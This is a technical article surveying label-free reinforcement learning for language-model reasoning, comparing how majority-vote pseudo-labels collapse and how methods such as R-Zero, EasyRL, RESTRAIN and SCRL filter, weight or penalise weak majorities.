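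A developer can watch for this without gold labels by tracking the *flip rate*, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises when several answers have similar vote counts and falls as one answer becomes dominant for each problem. In these runs, the flip rate fell before accuracy did, so a drop may be an early warning. However, the flip rate also falls when the dominant answers are correct, so a developer can't use it to distinguish the two cases.

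Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to modify TTRL in three ways. They reduced the reward on problems whose majority answer kept changing, gave a small reward to losing answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and sometimes skipped problems that had once been contested but now showed high agreement. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

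The skipping rule conflicts with an agreement threshold applied at each step, which would keep a problem once its rollouts agreed, whatever had happened before. Lin and colleagues treat recent agreement on a problem whose rollouts used to disagree as a warning sign, because the model's own updates may have produced it.

### Stopping early, freezing labels and keeping the top third

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid the fall in accuracy. The simplest was early stopping. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with gold labels, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step, so this small labelled sample was enough to decide when to stop. But early stopping only preserves the best result SRT has reached, which on DAPO was still a quarter below the result of training with gold labels.

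Another remedy is to store the untrained model's labels, which was the more stable option in the earlier comparison. A stored label can't switch to 1 when the model starts answering 1 more often, so the wrong labels remain but their number doesn't grow.

The last remedy is to train only on the questions with the most agreement. Shafayat and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per DAPO question from the untrained model, ranked the questions by vote share and kept the top third, about 5,800. This agreement threshold is set by rank instead of a fixed vote share, so it would keep a third of any dataset, even one on which the model rarely agreed with itself. They applied the filter only once, but SRT continued to relabel every question in the subset at each training step.

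On this subset, the model did not collapse in three passes, or nearly 1,100 steps, about twice as long as it took to peak on the full dataset. It became roughly as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with gold labels. Ranking the questions by how often the untrained model answered them correctly, which requires gold labels, worked about as well. Training on the same questions also kept Qwen3-14B-Base from collapsing, even though they were selected using the smaller model's rollouts. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still lead to collapse.

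Higher label accuracy is one plausible reason for the delay. Vote share usually rises with correctness, so the subset probably had fewer wrong majorities to start the loop. The subset's smaller size, or the fact that the model saw each question three times, may also have contributed, since SRT had been stable on the small AIME set without any filter. Training on a random third of DAPO would show how much of the benefit comes from agreement. Shafayat and colleagues suggest another explanation. The average reward on the selected questions quickly rose to about 0.9, so most rollouts already matched the majority and the updates had little left to reinforce, whether the majority was right or wrong.

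## R-Zero: keeping self-written questions with middling agreement

Filtering DAPO for high agreement kept SRT stable, but most rollouts soon matched the majority and the model had little left to learn from those questions. R-Zero avoids such questions by setting an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. It also needs no existing question set, because a second copy of the model writes the questions.

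### A Challenger and a Solver

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same model. One, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. Each round has three stages.

1. The Challenger learns to write questions that divide the Solver. The Solver, which doesn't change at this stage, answers each question ten times. If p is the vote share of its most frequent answer, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|. That is 1 when five of the ten answers match, 0.6 when three or seven match, and 0 when all ten match. The Challenger loses part of this reward if many questions in the same batch have similar wording.
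2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. A question stays if between three and seven answers match the most frequent one, which becomes its label.
3. The Solver trains on the stored questions and labels with GRPO for 15 steps. The next round then starts with new questions and new labels.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 8,000 questions pass the filter. The Challenger is prompted to answer each question it writes, but the label comes only from the Solver's votes.

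### The most useful questions have the least certain labels

GRPO learns from differences between the rewards in a group of rollouts, and a unanimous group has none. If a fraction p of the rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the distance between the current Solver and the best one it could become is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where the constant β controls how freely the model can change. By this measure, the Solver has the most to learn from questions it gets right half the time.

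In the argument, p is the Solver's chance of being right, but R-Zero can measure only how often the Solver's answers agree. A vote share of one half produces the same large update whether the label is right or wrong, and a label with half the votes is usually less reliable than one with nearly all of them.

In the mixed set from Example B, with ten rollouts per question and a lower limit of three matching answers, 94% of the questions pass and 81% of their labels are right. Adding R-Zero's upper limit of seven reduces retention to 57%, and label accuracy falls to 74% because 91% of the labels it removes are right. The upper limit removes two thirds of the easy questions but fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels from concentrated errors, because a wrong answer with a probability of 0.6 usually gets seven votes or fewer.

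On other data, an upper limit on agreement would remove many wrong labels. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains a model on questions about videos and computes the answers by running code, so majority votes could be checked against those answers. The majority answer would have been wrong for 52.5% of 7,420 groups of eight rollouts. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight rollouts chose the same wrong option. An upper limit would discard these groups, which a lower limit alone would keep, although any group that stayed unanimous would provide no learning signal under GRPO. In another 26.3%, at least one rollout chose the right option but was outvoted, and many of those groups could fall inside a band like R-Zero's.

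Other systems also keep questions from the middle of the range. *RISE* (2026) applies a two-sided band to self-written questions about images, then requires each question to pass two further checks, one of which also takes its pseudo-label into account. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) ranks questions by the Solver's uncertainty and trains on those in the middle of the ranking. Its band therefore shifts as the model changes, whereas R-Zero's stays at three to seven votes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* also shows the Challenger up to five example questions to keep its questions close to real problems.

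### Three rounds of gains and falling label accuracy

To measure label accuracy, Huang and colleagues took 200 filtered questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. They also checked the labels against answers from Google's Gemini. The table shows both accuracy measurements for Qwen3-4B-Base, along with its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. The last two rows show a version in which one model plays both roles.

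| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| Label accuracy, GPT-4o as key | – | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
| Label accuracy, Gemini as key | – | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| One model: mathematics score | 42.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| One model: label accuracy | – | 63% | 47% | 33% | 34% |

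By the third round, the two answer keys differ by 14 points, nearly as much as the 16-point fall measured with GPT-4o. The decline in label accuracy is therefore more certain than its exact level. Harder questions explain part of the decline. The first-round Solver matched GPT-4o on 59% of first-round questions but only 47% of third-round questions.

Most of the improvement in mathematics came in the first round, when the labels were most accurate. Over three rounds, the average on three general reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 26.3% to 31.2%. Training the Challenger accounts for only part of the gain in mathematics, since the Solver still reached 45.0% when an untrained Challenger wrote the questions. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6% to 53.7% with a trained Challenger, and reached 52.1% with an untrained one, about two thirds of the gain.

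Removing the agreement filter lowered the mathematics score from 49.1% to 47.4% and the general score from 31.2% to 26.7%, close to its starting value. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous or badly posed questions, on which they expect low agreement. But the experiment removed the upper and lower limits on agreement together, so it doesn't show whether the benefit came from dropping questions with too little agreement or too much. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score more, to 45.8%.

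### Why the gains didn't last

The mathematics score fell by 2.6 points in the fourth round but stayed well above the starting level. Smaller models peaked sooner, Qwen3-1.7B-Base after two rounds and Qwen3-0.6B-Base after one.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. The smallest model peaked when its label accuracy was still 71%, while the 4B model kept improving until its label accuracy had fallen to 49%. The researchers suggest that training only on self-written data also makes a model's output less varied and amplifies its biases. Their comparison rules out a single level of label accuracy at which every model starts to decline, but wrong labels could still be a cause, since a larger model may tolerate more of them.

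Many of the questions may have had no correct label. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) took 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge whether they were valid. The share of invalid questions grew over the rounds, and filtering by agreement, here with a band from 0.3 to 0.8, raised it further. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to serve as quality control. One explanation is that rollouts on a flawed question often split between a few readings, which gives middling agreement, while the upper limit removes sound questions that are easy for the Solver.

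The same paper tested whether invalid questions harm training. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on two sets of 1,273 questions that shared 766 valid ones. The remaining 507 questions were invalid in the first set, and in the second GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while trying to keep their subject and difficulty. The comparison indicated that invalid questions contribute to the Solver's decline. The paper also found that R-Zero's repetition penalty, which compares wording, can treat mathematically equivalent questions as different, so the Challenger can repeat itself without losing reward.

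### EasyRL: rising accuracy on the pool, falling accuracy in training

EasyRL, the method in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, uses existing questions and moves from 2,000 easy ones with gold labels to 18,000 harder ones without. The model first trains on the labelled questions, then answers each unlabelled question twice. EasyRL accepts matching answers, reconsiders some conflicting ones and leaves the rest for the next round. Each round of training also includes the 2,000 gold labels, so the model never trains on pseudo-labels alone.

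The paper reports that label quality rises from round to round. The figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show that this depends on which questions are counted.

| Round | Questions the model labels | Both answers match | Labels kept | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 18,000 | 19% | 7,844 | 41% |
| 2 | All 18,000 again | 31% | 9,328 | 46% |
| 2 | Only those left from round 1 | 17% | 4,289 | 29% |
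| 3 | All 18,000 again | 32% | 9,438 | 46% |
| 3 | Only those left from round 2 | 6% | 1,055 | 14% |

EasyRL's label accuracy rises when each new model relabels the whole pool, so the model is improving. But each round trains on newly selected questions, and the accuracy of those labels falls from 41% to 29% and then 14%. The easy questions leave the pool first, and each round adds fewer labels than the last. R-Zero's labels also became less accurate as its questions got harder.

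Most of the kept labels come from questions on which the two answers disagreed. In the first round, about 3,500 questions had matching answers and about 4,350 didn't. The paper describes its setting of 0.3 as a limit on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. But with two answers, entropy is 0 if they match and about 0.69 if they differ, so a limit of 0.3 would reject every disagreement. The counts instead fit the appendix's description, in which the method keeps 30% of the disagreements. Entropy can't rank those questions, because they all have the same value.

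This may also explain why drawing more samples lowered label accuracy. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, requiring four matching answers instead of two reduced the share of unanimous questions from 17% to 7%, and the accuracy of the kept labels overall fell from 32% to 28%. Four matching answers are stronger evidence that a label is correct, but fewer of the kept labels had unanimous support.

Despite these labels, the 7B model's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.5% to 45.3%, 46.6% and 50.6% over three rounds. GRPO on the 2,000 gold labels alone gave 43.3%, and gold labels for all 20,000 questions gave 49.5%. Nearly all of the last round's gain comes from four more correct answers on AIME and two more on AMC, which have only 30 and 40 questions, so it is less reliable than it looks. Over five rounds, the 1.5B model averaged 37.1%, 38.6%, 40.3%, 40.4% and 39.5%, so the benefit had levelled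 off by the fourth.

### Requiring a clear lead over the runner-up

Like ScPO's pair weights, R-Zero's band does not account for how close the runner-up came to winning. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit for this in its DiagEvo system. The Solver answers each question twelve times, and a question stays if the leading answer has between three and nine votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. A 5–4 lead fails because the ratio is only 1.25, but a 5–3 lead passes. The concentrated error in Example B would usually pass too, because the most common wrong answer is three times as likely as the right one.

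DiagEvo also changes the questions. A separate model compares a failed rollout with one that matched the label and records in a memory the reasoning mistake behind the difference. The Challenger then writes questions that target recurring mistakes. The average question grew from 46 to 169 words over the rounds without this memory, but settled near 73 words when it was used.

Wei and colleagues measured label accuracy on 200 new questions per round, with human-checked answers. With a band like R-Zero's and no memory, the accuracy of the Solver's votes fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. With the memory, fifth-round accuracy was 72%, and with the ratio limit as well it was 75%, a difference of only six questions. These figures cover all 200 questions, including those the filter would reject, so they measure the Solver's overall voting accuracy rather than the accuracy of the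 retained labels.

For Qwen3-8B-Base, the full system reached an average of 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero. Removing the ratio limit lowered the average by 1.4 points. A looser ratio of 1.2 gave 71.6%, and a stricter one of 2.0 gave 71.3%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the strict ratio removed too many questions, but they didn't measure retention. The score peaked in the fifth round and fell to 71.4% by the seventh, so the extra filter and the memory delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. They used 600 labelled questions to choose when to stop training.

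### Removing only what the model already answers consistently

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, test separately whether a question is sound and whether it is useful. Given only a topic, the model writes a question, a solution and a candidate answer. It must then reach the same answer twice more, once without seeing its solution and once after rewording the question. For each question that passes, the model being trained generates several rollouts, and a gate removes the question only if every rollout matches the candidate answer.

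R-Zero uses vote share for both purposes, so its upper limit also removes questions whose labels won eight or nine votes out of ten, and those labels are often right. The gate keeps these questions. It also keeps questions where every rollout gives the same answer but that answer differs from the candidate, although either answer could then be wrong.

The filters improved MMLU results for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. It scored 37.5% before training and 42.7% after training on unfiltered questions. Checking the answers raised this to 45.4%, and adding the gate raised it to 47.7%. Sick and colleagues don't report how many questions the gate removed.

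This gain doesn't carry over directly to majority rewards, because it came from a different training method. A slowly updated copy of the model is given the candidate answer and solution, and the model, which is given neither, learns to match the copy's word-by-word probabilities. The candidate answer is therefore a hint that need not fully determine the copy's predictions. When Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced 75% of the candidate answers with wrong ones, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 points for a model that imitated the generated answers. Training with GRPO on the same self-written data, with rollouts rewarded for matching the candidate answer, left the model at 37.3%, slightly below where it started.

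## RESTRAIN: weighting weak majorities instead of discarding them

RESTRAIN keeps every question and varies how much the model learns from it, whereas agreement thresholds, including R-Zero's band, either keep a question or drop it. It also gives some credit to every answer among the rollouts, not just the most frequent one. Researchers at Meta and three universities released the method in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026.

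### Right answers among the losing votes

*RESTRAIN* motivates its method by measuring how reliable majority votes are on DAPO questions. The researchers sampled 64 rollouts per question from Qwen3-4B-Base and from OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1. They grouped the questions by the leading answer's vote count, then measured how often that answer was right and how often at least one of the 64 rollouts was right. The leading answer was much less reliable when it had few votes. At least one rollout was right far more often than the leading answer was, so on many questions the model had reached the right answer but a wrong one had received more votes.

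The RESTRAIN paper repeated the measurement with 32 rollouts from Qwen3-4B-Base after training it to convergence with two of the method's three parts, the weights for answers and for questions. As the leading answer's vote count fell, its accuracy again fell steadily. The chance that at least one rollout was right fell steeply at very low counts, where often none was. One right rollout among dozens can also be luck, and the vote doesn't show which one it is.

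*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a threshold affects such questions. Of 32 rollouts, 18 share a wrong answer, 10 give the right one and 4 give other wrong answers. A threshold of 50% keeps the question, and the majority reward then makes the ten correct rollouts less likely. A threshold of 60% avoids this by discarding the question, but no threshold on vote share lets the model learn from the ten correct rollouts.

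### Weights for answers, weights for questions and a penalty

RESTRAIN treats each distinct answer as the label in turn, computes the GRPO loss for each and adds the losses up with weights. If an answer has vote share f, its weight is

w = g(f) / (sum of g over all the distinct answers), with g(f) = exp(−(f − 1)² / (2σ²)).

The constant σ controls how strongly the weights favour frequent answers. At the paper's setting of 0.5, g(f) is exp(−2(1 − f)²). The Henry problem's five rollouts split 3-1-1, which gives the following weights.

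1. The answer 25 has a share of 0.6, so g is exp(−0.32) = 0.726.
2. The answers 40 and 45 each have a share of 0.2, so g is exp(−1.28) = 0.278 for each.
3. The three values add up to 1.282. Dividing by this total gives weights of 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22.

For a 2-2-1 split, g is 0.487, 0.487 and 0.278, which gives weights of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. The two leading answers get equal weight, so no tie-breaking rule is needed.

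Without the rescaling that GRPO implementations add, the weighted sum of losses has the same effect as rewarding each rollout with its own answer's weight. In the 3-1-1 split, the average reward is then 0.43, with the three leading rollouts 0.14 above it and the other two 0.21 below. Under the majority reward, those gaps would be 0.4 and 0.6, so the weighted update has the same direction but about a third of the strength. In the 2-2-1 split, all four leading rollouts are 0.03 above the average, whereas a majority reward would have strengthened one of the tied answers and weakened the other.

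By the same calculation, weighting gives an outvoted answer only limited help. In the 18-10 example, if the four other answers all differ, the right answer gets a weight of 0.23 and the wrong leader 0.41. This puts the right rollouts 0.08 below the average, compared with 0.56 below under the majority reward, so the update still makes them less likely, but only about a seventh as strongly. *RESTRAIN* argues that a single right rollout is enough to provide a valid positive signal. That signal exists, but it outweighs the opposing ones only when the right answer has nearly as many votes as the leader.

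Each question also gets a weight u, which multiplies its whole loss. u is g applied to the leading answer's vote share, measured once on the untrained model and then stored. The weight is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.73 for a 3-1-1 split and 0.49 for a 2-2-1 split. It is still 0.17 when 16 rollouts all give different answers, so even the least certain question contributes to training.

The remaining part is a penalty for questions with almost no agreement. If the leading answer has fewer than κ votes, RESTRAIN sets every reward to 0 and subtracts a constant δ from every rollout's score relative to the average. With δ at 1, each rollout gets −1 before the question's weight is applied, which is large next to the adjustments of 0.14 and 0.21 above. The update makes all the sampled responses less likely, including any correct ones, and is meant to lead the model to produce different responses.

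The experiments used 16 rollouts and set κ to 3, so the penalty applied only when the leading answer had one or two votes, at most 12.5% of the total. With five rollouts, the leading answer always has at least 20% of the votes, so the same percentage cutoff would never trigger the penalty.

### Close to gold labels, with help from science questions

The researchers trained two models on 14,000 English-language questions from DAPO and trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on 5,000 synthetic questions. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, four in mathematics and two in science. For the synthetic questions, the reference labels in the last row came from a Qwen3-4B model instead of an answer key.

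| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | OctoThinker 8B, DAPO | Qwen3-4B-Base, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.2% | 38.0% |
| Majority reward (TTRL) | 42.2% | 30.6% | 41.8% |
| Majority reward, high-agreement questions only | 42.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Stored majority labels | 43.1% | 32.8% | 41.4% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% | 49.5% |
| Reference labels | 51.4% | 39.6% | 53.0% |

When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on DAPO, a mathematics dataset, RESTRAIN came within 0.4 points of gold labels overall. The gap was wider on the four mathematics benchmarks, where RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, gold labels 49.0% and the majority reward 40.0%. Results on the science benchmarks narrowed the overall gap, especially those on the science and engineering part of MMLU, where RESTRAIN reached 80.9% and gold labels 73.7%. The researchers suspect that gold labels overfit the model to mathematics, but they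 did not test this. A change in how reliably the model states its chosen option in a readable form could have a similar effect.

Filtering for high agreement barely helped here, but in experiments by Shafayat and colleagues it brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to roughly the performance it reached with gold labels. The filter's benefit therefore seems to depend on the model or on training details.

RESTRAIN also did more than teach OctoThinker to repeat its old majority answers, which would have left its voting accuracy about the same. On MATH-500, voting accuracy rose from 64.4% to 74.8% with RESTRAIN and to 67.4% with the majority reward. Single-answer accuracy reached 62.1% with RESTRAIN and 56.5% with the majority reward.

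In further tests on five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.6% with RESTRAIN, 40.5% with the majority reward and 45.1% with gold labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little from any of the three methods, rising from 19.4% to 20.6% with RESTRAIN and to 21.8% with gold labels.

### Removing one part at a time

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time and retrained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO.

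| Version | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51.0% |
| Majority answer as the only label | 37.5% |
| Equal weight for every answer | 37.6% |
| No penalty, low-agreement questions kept | 42.1% |
| No penalty, low-agreement questions discarded | 41.7% |
| No question weights | 47.7% |

Training collapsed when the majority answer was the only label, even with the question weights and the penalty in place. It collapsed sooner when every answer had equal weight, because answers with a single vote are mostly wrong and together can outweigh the majority answer. The results for different values of σ show that the weights have to fall between these two extremes.

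| σ | Weights for 3-1-1 | Weights for 2-2-1 | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 40.0% |
| 0.25 | 96%, 2%, 2% | 47%, 47%, 5% | 42.2% |
| 0.5 | 57%, 22%, 22% | 39%, 39%, 22% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 39%, 31%, 31% | 35%, 35%, 30% | 37.0% |

Removing the question weights lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, all on the science benchmarks, while the mathematics average stayed at about 46%. The weights mattered more for stability, since accuracy dropped sharply after 1,500 steps without them. Recomputing the weights from the current model made training collapse after about 100 steps. Recomputing labels can also cause collapse.

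Setting δ to 0 gives the most direct evidence on filtering. All answers to a question below the limit then get the same reward and no penalty, so the model learns nothing from that question, just as if a threshold had removed it. This version scored 41.7%, compared with 42.1% for the version that kept those questions with ordinary answer weights. Discarding the questions with the least agreement therefore made little difference. Both versions scored about the same as the plain majority reward, so answer weighting alone brought no clear gain. The 9-point improvement appeared only when weighting was combined with the penalty.

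The penalty's limit also had to be set precisely.

| Limit κ | Penalised if the leader has at most | As a vote share | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 16 votes | 6% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 2 of 16 votes | 12.5% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 4 of 16 votes | 25% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 7 of 16 votes | 44% | 37.5% |

A limit of 2 penalises a question only if all 16 answers differ, and the result is about the same as with no penalty. Limits of 5 and 8 also penalise questions with moderate agreement, where the right answer is often among the 16. With five rollouts, the equivalent limits would penalise every question that fails a two-of-five or three-of-five rule, respectively. The scores for a limit of 8 are identical on all six benchmarks to those of the run with the majority answer as the only label, which suggests a copying error.

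δ was 1 in all four runs, so these results don't show that two of five or three of five would be a bad threshold for discarding questions. Setting δ to 0 with limits of 5 and 8 would test this, but *RESTRAIN* reports no such runs. It also doesn't report how many questions fell below each limit, so its retention rates can't be compared with those of other systems.

The method's sensitivity to its settings is another reason for caution. Moving the limit from 2 to 3 affects only questions whose leading answer has exactly two votes, yet it raised the average by 8.5 points. Changing σ or δ to the nearest tested value lowered it by at least 7 points. Averaging over 16 sampled answers per benchmark question reduces noise in testing but not variation between training runs, so an unusually good run at the chosen settings could explain part of these differences. However, the same settings also beat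 the majority reward on the other models and datasets.

### A shorter run by another group

A later comparison found much less benefit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, trained four models on the same 14,000 DAPO questions for one pass. They used a separate labelled set to choose the best checkpoint, then tested it. The averages below cover eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding.

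| Model | Untrained | Majority reward | RESTRAIN | Resampled votes | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 11.9% | 18.4% | 17.0% | 20.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 17.2% | 27.0% | 26.2% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.7% | 34.5% | 34.8% | 37.1% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.8% | 23.5% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 27.4% |

RESTRAIN did worse than the plain majority reward on three of the four models and scored 5 to 8 points below training on gold labels. The different setup may explain much of this. The original experiments allowed up to 20 passes, during which the majority reward collapsed while RESTRAIN kept improving. Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from a short run, which hides any later collapse and leaves less time for slow gains. They were also comparing RESTRAIN with their own method, which they had more reason to tune. Even so, their results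 suggest that RESTRAIN mainly prevents collapse, which a developer with a few gold labels could also do by stopping early.

Their own method, shown in the "Resampled votes" column, uses a different way to give weak majorities less weight. Under ordinary majority voting, a rollout's reward depends partly on which other rollouts are in its group, so a right answer with 40% support may win the vote in one group and lose it in the next. For each of 16 training rollouts, the method forms many groups from a pool of 32, holds a vote in each and averages the results. Answers that win clearly keep nearly their full reward, while the positive and negative updates partly cancel when the vote is close. This beat the ordinary majority reward by 1.7 to 2.6 points. Late in training, it also left fewer questions on which none of the 16 rollouts was right.

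### Checking the runner-up

Neither kind of averaging can make a correct answer the label when it is clearly outvoted. TRUER does this with a second model that judges solutions. Shen and colleagues train the judge on questions with gold labels, emphasising incorrect majority answers and correct minority answers, and then freeze it. When another model trains on unlabelled questions, the judge checks the leading answer and, if it rejects that, the runner-up. If it rejects both, the question gets no label.

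On 370 MATH-500 questions, with a judge trained on the other 130, this removed 73% of the rewards that majority voting had given to wrong responses. It gave 98% as many rewards to correct responses as majority voting did, including some for runner-up answers. Filters based on the margin between the top two answers lost more rewards for correct responses when they removed a similar number for wrong ones. Final accuracy rose by less than a point, because majority voting was already within about 1.2 points of gold labels on this set. On AMC, where Qwen3-1.7B's majority votes were less reliable, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.4%.

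## SCRL: giving no label when the leading answer is weak

Unlike TRUER, which needs gold labels to train its judge, SCRL (selective-complementary reinforcement learning) uses only the model's own rollouts. It rewards the leading answer only if that answer has enough votes and a clear lead over the runner-up, and it penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SCRL in March 2026 in *What If Consensus Lies?* and presented it at the ACL conference that July. They argue that weak majorities do extra harm because of how GRPO scales rewards.

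### How GRPO scales a weak vote

GRPO computes a rollout's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a fraction f of the rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0.

1. The average reward is f.
2. The variance is f(1 − f), so the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)).
3. Each rewarded rollout has an advantage of (1 − f)/√(f(1 − f)), which simplifies to √((1 − f)/f).
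4. Each of the others has an advantage of −√(f/(1 − f)).

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives both formulas for rewards of 0 and 1. For each token, GRPO then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

averaged over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts. A is the rollout's advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. If ε is 0.2, the objective gives no further credit once a token in a rewarded rollout has become 20% more likely.

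| Matching rollouts | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other rollout | Strength of the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 1.22 | −0.82 | 0.49 |
| Three of five | 0.82 | −1.22 | 0.49 |
| Four of five | 0.50 | −2.00 | 0.40 |
| Five of five | 0 | – | 0 |

A rollout that matches a two-vote label gets 1.5 times the advantage of one that matches a three-vote label, although the two-vote label is usually less reliable. Unanimous labels have no effect. In larger groups, the leading answer can have an even smaller share of the votes. If it has 4 votes out of 32, each matching rollout gets an advantage of 2.65. This scaling makes sense with an answer key, because a rare correct rollout is worth reinforcing strongly. Under majority voting, however, few rewarded rollouts mean an uncertain label, as Yu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious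 Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

The last column complicates this argument. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that a question's whole update equals √(f(1 − f)) times the difference between two average directions, one that makes the rewarded rollouts more likely and one that makes the others more likely. Agreement by two of five rollouts therefore has the same strength per question as agreement by three of five, because the larger advantage applies to fewer rollouts. High agreement can also do harm, as the third column shows. If four of five rollouts agree on a wrong answer, the one correct rollout gets an advantage of −2, the largest in magnitude in the table.

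Dropping the division changes the strength to f(1 − f), which is again the same whether two or three of five rollouts match. The division matters more at the extremes, multiplying a question's update by 4.6 when 5% or 95% of rollouts match, compared with 2 when half do.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Replacing GRPO's scaling raised accuracy after TTRL from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 (about one and a half questions) and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. They describe the replacement both as removing the normalisation and as using fixed advantages, but these aren't equivalent, because fixed advantages also let unanimous votes change the model. In a separate test on three models, they added fixed advantages of +1 and −1 to a version that already filtered its rollouts, and average accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The scaling seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

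Another option is to keep weak labels but limit how much they update the model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes doing this with preference pairs and a setting proportional to vote share. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 45.8% on AMC, compared with 42.0% when the setting was the same for every question. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still collapsed on AIME 2025, as it had with TTRL.

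### A share threshold and a lead

SCRL gives the leading answer a positive label only if its vote share is at least 0.375 and exceeds the runner-up's by more than 0.125. With 64 rollouts, this means at least 24 votes and a lead of at least nine. Otherwise no answer gets a positive label.

The leading answer has a 0.6 share of the votes in both a 3-2 split and a 3-1-1 split, so a share threshold can't separate them. Its lead over the runner-up is 0.2 in the first split and 0.4 in the second. Both splits meet SCRL's usual margin of 0.125, but only the 3-1-1 split meets the 0.25 margin that its developers also tested.

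In Example B, the invented mixed set, the leading answer is right in 25% of the 3-2 splits and 77% of the 3-1-1 splits. Only questions with a concentrated error can produce a 3-2 split in this set, because no other wrong answers match. Adding the 0.25 margin to a three-of-five rule lowers retention from 71% to 69% and raises label accuracy from 81% to 83%. The gap between the two kinds of split would probably be smaller on real questions, since scattered errors sometimes match by chance.

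SCRL's usual settings filter much less with five rollouts than with 64. With five, any untied leading answer is ahead by at least one vote, a margin of 0.2, and two votes give it a share of 0.4. Both values meet SCRL's thresholds, so it accepts any untied leading answer with at least two votes, even in a 2-1-1-1 split. Raising the required margin to 0.25 would reject both 2-1-1-1 and 3-2 splits, although the 2-1-1-1 labels in Example B are 85% correct.

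A wrong answer can also have a clear lead. In the TRUER example, a wrong answer gets 18 of 32 votes and the right one gets 10. SCRL would give the wrong answer a positive label because its share is 0.56 and its lead is 0.25.

### Penalising rare and uncertain answers

When votes are widely spread, it is hard to tell which answer is right but easier to find some that are wrong. SCRL gives an answer a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was at least as uncertain as average while writing the rollouts that reached it. Uncertainty here is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over each rollout. The entropy condition is meant to keep rare correct answers from getting negative labels. For Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2024, entropy averaged 0.208 for correct rollouts and 0.288 for incorrect ones.

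If an answer's vote share is p, its rollouts earn

- p if the answer has the positive label,
- p − 0.125, which is below zero, if it has a negative label,
- 0 if it has neither.

SCRL then subtracts 0.1 times the difference between the answer's average entropy and the question's average.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any factor common to all the rewards. If three of five rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, multiplying the rewards by p = 0.6 leaves the advantages unchanged. The size of p therefore matters only relative to the negative rewards and the entropy term.

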